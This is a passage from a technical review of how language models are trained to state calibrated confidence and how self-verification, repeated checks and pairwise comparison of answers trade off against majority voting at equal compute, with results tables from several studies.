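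The table also shows that the model trained with RLCR had an AUROC of 0.824 on the mathematics tests, compared with 0.719 for the untrained model. This qualifies Wang and colleagues' claim that RLCR lowers calibration error without improving discrimination, which they base on the fact that AUROC didn't rise during training.

Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, replace written numbers with two reserved tokens, one for high confidence and one for low, and compute the confidence from their logits with the same formula as P(True). This readout is differentiable, so the software can calculate how a small change in each weight would change the confidence. Training can then reduce the squared error directly, without depending on the model to write a better number by chance.

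A readout also removes the randomness of sampled text. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right and the model writes "90%" half the time and "50%" the other half, its expected Brier penalty is 0.04 higher than if it always wrote "70%".

Fan and colleagues tested their method, CREDO, with Qwen3-8B. In one training run on mathematics, it reached 75.3% accuracy, an ECE of 0.094 and an AUROC of 0.933. RLCR averaged 68.2% accuracy, an ECE of 0.159 and an AUROC of 0.831 over three runs. When they trained on programming and tested on mathematics, CREDO's ECE was 0.117, compared with 0.170 for RLCR. Part of the improvement comes not from the readout but from making the model learn more from attempts whose outcome was far from its confidence. Without this, the AUROC in mathematics fell to 0.904.

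The readout's target, like CalibSFT's, mixes the answer's correctness with the model's success rate on the question. This pulls the confidence away from the chance that the answer is right and towards the average for the question. For example, if the model gets a question right half the time but could recognise a particular answer as 90% likely to be right, the optimal readout for that answer is about 0.73, given an equal mix and eight attempts.

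### Better ranking or lower confidence

Much of the improvement comes from lowering confidence overall. On HotpotQA, RLCR's Brier score was 0.21, compared with 0.37 after correctness training. Stating 62% for every answer would have given about 0.235, so lowering confidence could alone account for more than four fifths of the improvement. In Guo and colleagues' results, the Brier score fell from 0.504 to 0.166, and a constant 36% would have given 0.230, which is also more than four fifths of the improvement. Both trained models scored better than the constant, so they also learned something about which answers were right.

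Some of that information was already in the models' token probabilities. Fan and colleagues recalculated each model's confidence by averaging over the digits it might have written, much as Lin and colleagues did with GPT-3. This needs no further training. The table gives the AUROC in the subject each model was trained on, except for the untrained model. DCPO is another method with a calibration reward, which scores the answer and the confidence separately:

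| Training | Maths: written number | Maths: average over digits | Code: written number | Code: average over digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.644 | 0.765 | 0.690 | 0.782 |
| Correctness only | 0.775 | 0.864 | 0.753 | 0.833 |
| RLCR | 0.831 | 0.852 | 0.815 | 0.818 |
| DCPO | 0.848 | 0.858 | 0.776 | 0.849 |

RLCR's written numbers rank answers better than those of the model trained only on correctness, but this advantage disappears when confidence is computed as the average over digits. In these tests, RLCR therefore seems mainly to have made the model write down information it already had. Averaging doesn't replace calibration training, though, because the correctness-only model's ECE stayed at 0.192 in mathematics and 0.155 in code.

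Trained confidence may also depend more on the question than on the answer. CALIBER compares a model's confidence before and after it sees its own solution. Outside mathematics, the 7B model's confidence rose by an average of 5.0 points when the answer was right and fell by 3.6 when it was wrong, so seeing the solution widened the gap between right and wrong answers by less than nine points. Kapoor and colleagues kept the correctness labels in the training data but replaced the answers with wrong ones, so that the model could learn only from the questions. It still did surprisingly well, about as well as a probe of the original model's hidden states, but clearly worse than when trained with the real answers.

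### Confident errors

In Guo and colleagues' study, the share of wrong answers with a stated confidence above 70% fell from 88.6% before training to 3.9% after. This is a large improvement for a user who trusts any answer above 70%, but a model that always stated its overall accuracy of 36% would reduce that share to zero, because none of its answers, right or wrong, would be above 70%. A fairer test keeps a fixed share of the most confident answers and counts the errors among them.

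In Fan and colleagues' results for mathematics, 7.3% of the most confident half of the answers were wrong after correctness training, 4.8% after RLCR and 1.4% with CREDO. In code, the figures were 20.3%, 19.1% and 11.5%. RLCR cut the ECE in code from 0.182 to 0.075 but barely reduced errors among the answers a user would trust most, partly because its overall accuracy in code was slightly lower. CREDO's lower error rates are also partly due to its higher accuracy.

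Overconfidence persists on unfamiliar questions. The 7B CALIBER model got only 5% of SimpleQA right, and its ECE of 0.296 means its average confidence could have been as high as 35%. Damani and colleagues had RLCR models answer the same question several times and added up the confidence they gave to different answers. Since only one answer can be right, the sum shouldn't exceed 100%. It was usually close to 100% on HotpotQA but often higher on other datasets, so the models still gave high confidence to contradictory answers.

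Even a perfectly calibrated model can have misconceptions. A calibration reward can train it to lower its confidence in them only if something in the question, the answer or its hidden states distinguishes them from right answers. In Tan and colleagues' tests, trained probes detected repeated errors better than P(True) did, so there is probably some information that training could still teach models to use. Testing this would require measuring trained confidence separately on repeated errors, which the main results of these studies don't report.

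## Spending more computation on the check

A developer who can't retrain a model can still get better verdicts by using more computation on checking. The developer can average several verdicts on the same answer, have the model compare candidate answers instead of judging each one alone, or let each check run longer. All three use computation that could instead generate more answers for a majority vote.

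### Averaging several verdicts

Suppose a model has given 100 wrong answers. With 80 of them it usually sees the mistake, but it slips at random and accepts each one in 20% of checks. The other 20 come from a misconception, and it accepts them every time. If the software keeps every answer that most verdicts approve, these are the wrong answers it keeps on average:

| Verdicts per answer | Kept through random slips | Kept through the misconception | Total |
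|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0 | 20 | 36.0 |
| 5 | 4.6 | 20 | 24.6 |
| 15 | 0.3 | 20 | 20.3 |

Averaging the verdicts of repeated checks removes nearly all of the random errors but none of the errors the checks share. It can also make the result worse. If the model accepts a particular wrong answer in 60% of checks, a majority vote over 15 checks accepts it 79% of the time.

When the errors of any two verdicts have a correlation of $\rho$, averaging $V$ verdicts reduces noise only as much as averaging this many independent ones:

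$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{V}{1+(V-1)\rho}$$

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models made rough estimates of quantities. The errors of two estimates by the same model had a correlation of 0.906, so 30 estimates gave about as much information as 1.1 independent ones. Errors in verdicts may be less correlated than errors in estimates, but where they are correlated, repeating the check can quickly stop helping.

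Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, built a benchmark of difficult cases left over from their experiments with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Other models either judged a single response or picked the right one from a pair:

| Model | Right responses accepted | Wrong responses rejected | Right choice in a pair | Right choice, majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.5% | 31.0% | 43.2% | 35.4% |
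| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.6% | 22.5% | 56.1% | 61.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73.5% | 44.5% | 58.0% | 58.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 75.4% | 56.5% | 80.0% | 89.1% |
| o1-preview | 100% | 68.8% | 84.5% | 92.0% |

GPT-4o was hardly better than a judge that accepts 76.5% of responses at random, which would reject 23.5% of the wrong ones. Voting made GPT-4o's choices worse because fewer than half of them were right to begin with. Voting helped o1-preview, but a majority vote over five independent choices, each right 84.5% of the time, would have been right 97% of the time, so o1-preview evidently got some pairs wrong repeatedly. These are old models judging another model's responses, and the cases were chosen to be hard, so the rates are weak evidence of how well current models judge ordinary answers.

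### Longer checks

Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, rejected more of the wrong responses than the original model and accepted slightly more of the right ones. This fits the idea that longer checks are better, but the two models were also trained differently.

How the model uses the extra tokens also matters. Zhao and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro rewrite each solution as a theorem with lemmas and proofs before looking for errors. On problems from AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, this lowered the share of wrong solutions the model accepted from 12% to 7% and the share of right ones it rejected from 11% to 7%. The AIME test had only six problems, and on the easier MATH problems the rewriting changed both rates by only one or two percentage points. Checking parts of a solution in separate conversations took extra calls and, on MATH, raised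 the share of wrong solutions accepted from 17% to 23%.

### Two hundred answers with fifty checks each

In their main experiment, Zhao and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro write 200 answers to each question and check each answer up to 50 times. The software scored an answer by the share of checks that approved it. If the top three scores were within five points and the answers disagreed, the model compared them in pairs, 100 times per pair. The table gives the number of questions answered correctly, including two sets from LiveBench, a collection of mathematics problems and logic puzzles:

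| Test | One answer | Majority of 200 | Checks only | Checks and comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (500 questions) | 426 | 460 | 457 | 467 |
| LiveBench mathematics (200) | 104 | 118 | 125 | 135 |
| LiveBench reasoning (140) | 63 | 75 | 94 | 97 |
| AIME 2024 (15) | 1 | 4 | 7 | 8 |

Each number comes from a single run. On MATH, the checks alone did slightly worse than the vote, and they beat it only when combined with the comparisons.

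A vote over 1,000 answers did no better than a vote over 200, because voting picks the most common answer. For one AIME problem, 124 of the 200 answers were "1" and only one was the correct answer, "601". The checks approved "601" 98% of the time and "1" 36% of the time, so self-verification selected the correct answer when a vote would not have.

Zhao and colleagues found that, on questions where at least one answer in the pool was right, the verifier chose a right answer more often when the pool was larger, even though it had more wrong answers to reject. They call this implicit scaling. Their explanation is that a larger pool is more likely to contain a right answer that is also rigorous and easy to verify.

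A larger pool of answers can make selection more accurate even if the verifier's verdicts don't improve. Suppose a verifier gives its top score to 10% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones, and gives all other answers the same lower score. The software picks the answer with the highest score and breaks ties at random. With one right and one wrong answer, usually neither gets the top score, and the software picks the right one only about 55% of the time. With 100 of each, about ten right answers and one wrong answer get the top score, so the software picks a right one about 91% of the time. If the two rates were reversed, a larger pool would lower accuracy by the same amount, so developers should test a pool of the size they intend to use.

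Checking an AIME answer once took about 13,000 tokens, so 10,000 checks per question cost roughly $650 at the prices of the time. Dropping poor answers after ten checks would cut that to about $200.

### Comparing candidates in pairs

When two answers disagree, the model can look for an error where they differ. Comparing answers also helps when a model rates nearly all of them highly. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a programming problem with 16 candidate solutions, 12 of which Qwen3-4B rated 10 out of 10. The model picked one that was too slow, but when it compared solutions in pairs, it picked a correct one.

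The method has the model rate both solutions in a pair from 1 to 10. Each solution's score is its share of wins, with each comparison weighted by the difference in ratings. A solution that wins 9 to 3 and loses 7 to 8 scores 0.86 instead of the 0.5 it would get if both comparisons counted equally. Sixteen solutions form 120 pairs, but the method uses at most 48 comparisons. It first gives every solution a minimum number of opponents, then pairs solutions with similar scores, where the order is most in doubt. On one programming benchmark, choosing pairs this way scored 76.3%, compared with 72.5% for random pairs.

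With 16 solutions per problem, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on the CodeContests programming problems was 66.1% when it rated each solution separately and 73.3% when it compared solutions with each other. Some of that gain may come from the extra calls that comparing takes, but comparing still did better when both methods had the same number of calls. With 64 calls for writing and checking together, Qwen3-4B averaged about 45% on programming with comparisons and 33% with individual ratings. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among eight patches for each of 300 software problems without running any code. Its first patch worked in 26.3% of cases, the one it rated highest in 28.3%, and the one that won its comparisons in 33.3%.

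This is stronger evidence that models can choose well among their own answers than Jiang and colleagues found in 2024, when models saw all the candidates in one long prompt. But comparing two solutions can't expose an error they share. Singh and colleagues also compare their method mainly with rating solutions individually and with merging them, rather than with majority voting, which is rarely possible for programs but is the obvious alternative in mathematics.

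### Checks against votes at equal cost

Many studies compare self-verification with a majority vote over the same number of answers, which leaves out the cost of the checks. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, count it. If a check takes $\lambda$ times as many tokens as an answer, then $S$ answers with $V$ checks each cost as much as

$$C = S(1+\lambda V)$$

answers alone. With checks as long as answers, 32 answers with four checks each cost as much as a vote over 160.

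They compared the two strategies over a wide range of budgets. In the table, the multiples are relative to the computation the vote needed:

| Model and test | Who checks | Computation to match the vote | Gain at a higher budget | Computation for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | Copy fine-tuned to verify | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH | Copy fine-tuned to verify | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
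| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | Same model | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | Same model | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |

The checks did better than the vote only when given a lot of computation, and this was also true for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model. The gains from unmodified self-checks are small enough to doubt. The MATH test had 128 problems, so a gain of 1.7% is about two problems. On graduate-level science questions, Llama-3.3-70B needed 256 times the computation to gain 2.5%, which is fewer than two of the 64 questions.

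Checking overtakes voting because the vote stops improving, at around 128 answers for Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, while checks can still find a correct answer that appears in only a few attempts. Zhao and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Their 200 answers with 50 checks each take as much computation as 10,200 answers if a check is as long as an answer, and on AIME a vote over 10,000 answers was no more accurate than one over 50.

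A developer with a lot of computation available also has to divide it between generating answers and checking them. For Llama-3.1-8B with a fine-tuned checker, Singhi and colleagues estimate that the best number of answers grows as $C^{0.57}$ and the best number of checks per answer as $C^{0.39}$, where $C$ is the total computation. With ten times the computation, the developer should therefore generate about 3.7 times as many answers and run about 2.5 times as many checks on each.

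The vote isn't always a safe baseline either. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that for small models, a vote over 64 answers was less accurate than a single answer on most hard science problems, because the models' most likely answer was wrong. Neither agreement among a few samples nor the spread of token probabilities could identify those problems in advance.

Weighting the votes by confidence may not help. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) tested seven such methods on eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations significantly beat a plain vote after a correction for the number of tests. That correction is strict, so the study could have missed small gains. The study also found that when a model reasons before answering, its wrong answers are more alike, which makes voting less effective, but it also gives fewer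 of them.

### Where extra checks are worth buying

*Variation in Verification* helps to explain which problems benefit from more computation. Its verifiers often solved the problem themselves and compared the results, but on hard problems their own solution was often wrong. In the hard group, 39.1% of the cases where they rejected a correct answer included such a wrong solution. Collecting more verdicts of the same kind would average out occasional mistakes, but it would not correct the errors of a verifier that can't solve the problem.

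The strength of the model that wrote the answer matters just as much. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Weaker models contradict themselves and make other visible mistakes, while stronger ones build a consistent argument on an early error. On a set of fairly easy problems, Gemma2-9B trailed Gemma2-27B by 10.3 points without checks, but by only 2.5 points when GPT-4o checked both models' answers.

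A stronger verifier helped most on problems of medium difficulty. On hard problems, its balanced accuracy (the average of the share of right answers it accepted and the share of wrong answers it rejected) levelled off at around 65% in mathematics and hardly rose in other subjects. When the answers came from strong models, neither verifier helped much, so replacing Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o made little difference.

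Singh and colleagues appear to disagree because they use a different standard of difficulty. Their largest gain, from 40.2% to 63.9%, was on problems they call hard, but a problem that a model solves 40% of the time has medium difficulty by the standard of *Variation in Verification*. The model's answers to such a problem usually include both right and wrong ones, so a check has something to choose between.

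### A rule for use

Before paying for extra self-checks, a developer should use graded examples from the task to compare them with a majority vote over more answers and with checks by a different model, each at the same total cost. For example, if each check is as long as an answer, generating eight answers and checking each three times costs as much as a vote over 32 answers. For the comparison with a different model, that model would check the same eight answers as many times as the budget allows. If software can't tell when two answers agree, as with most programs and proofs, the developer should replace the majority vote with a single unchecked answer as the baseline.

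The test includes a different model because Lu and colleagues found the largest gains when the verifier came from a different model family. The different model will still share some errors with the first. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39 between two judge models that differed only in their training seed, and at 0.24 on average between different models.

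The developer should choose the number of checks and the acceptance threshold on one set of examples and measure the result on another. It also helps to count how often the pool contains a right answer. In Zhao and colleagues' AIME test, 11 of the 15 problems had at least one right answer among their 200. Self-verification picked a right answer for eight of those problems, so better checks could have added at most three more.
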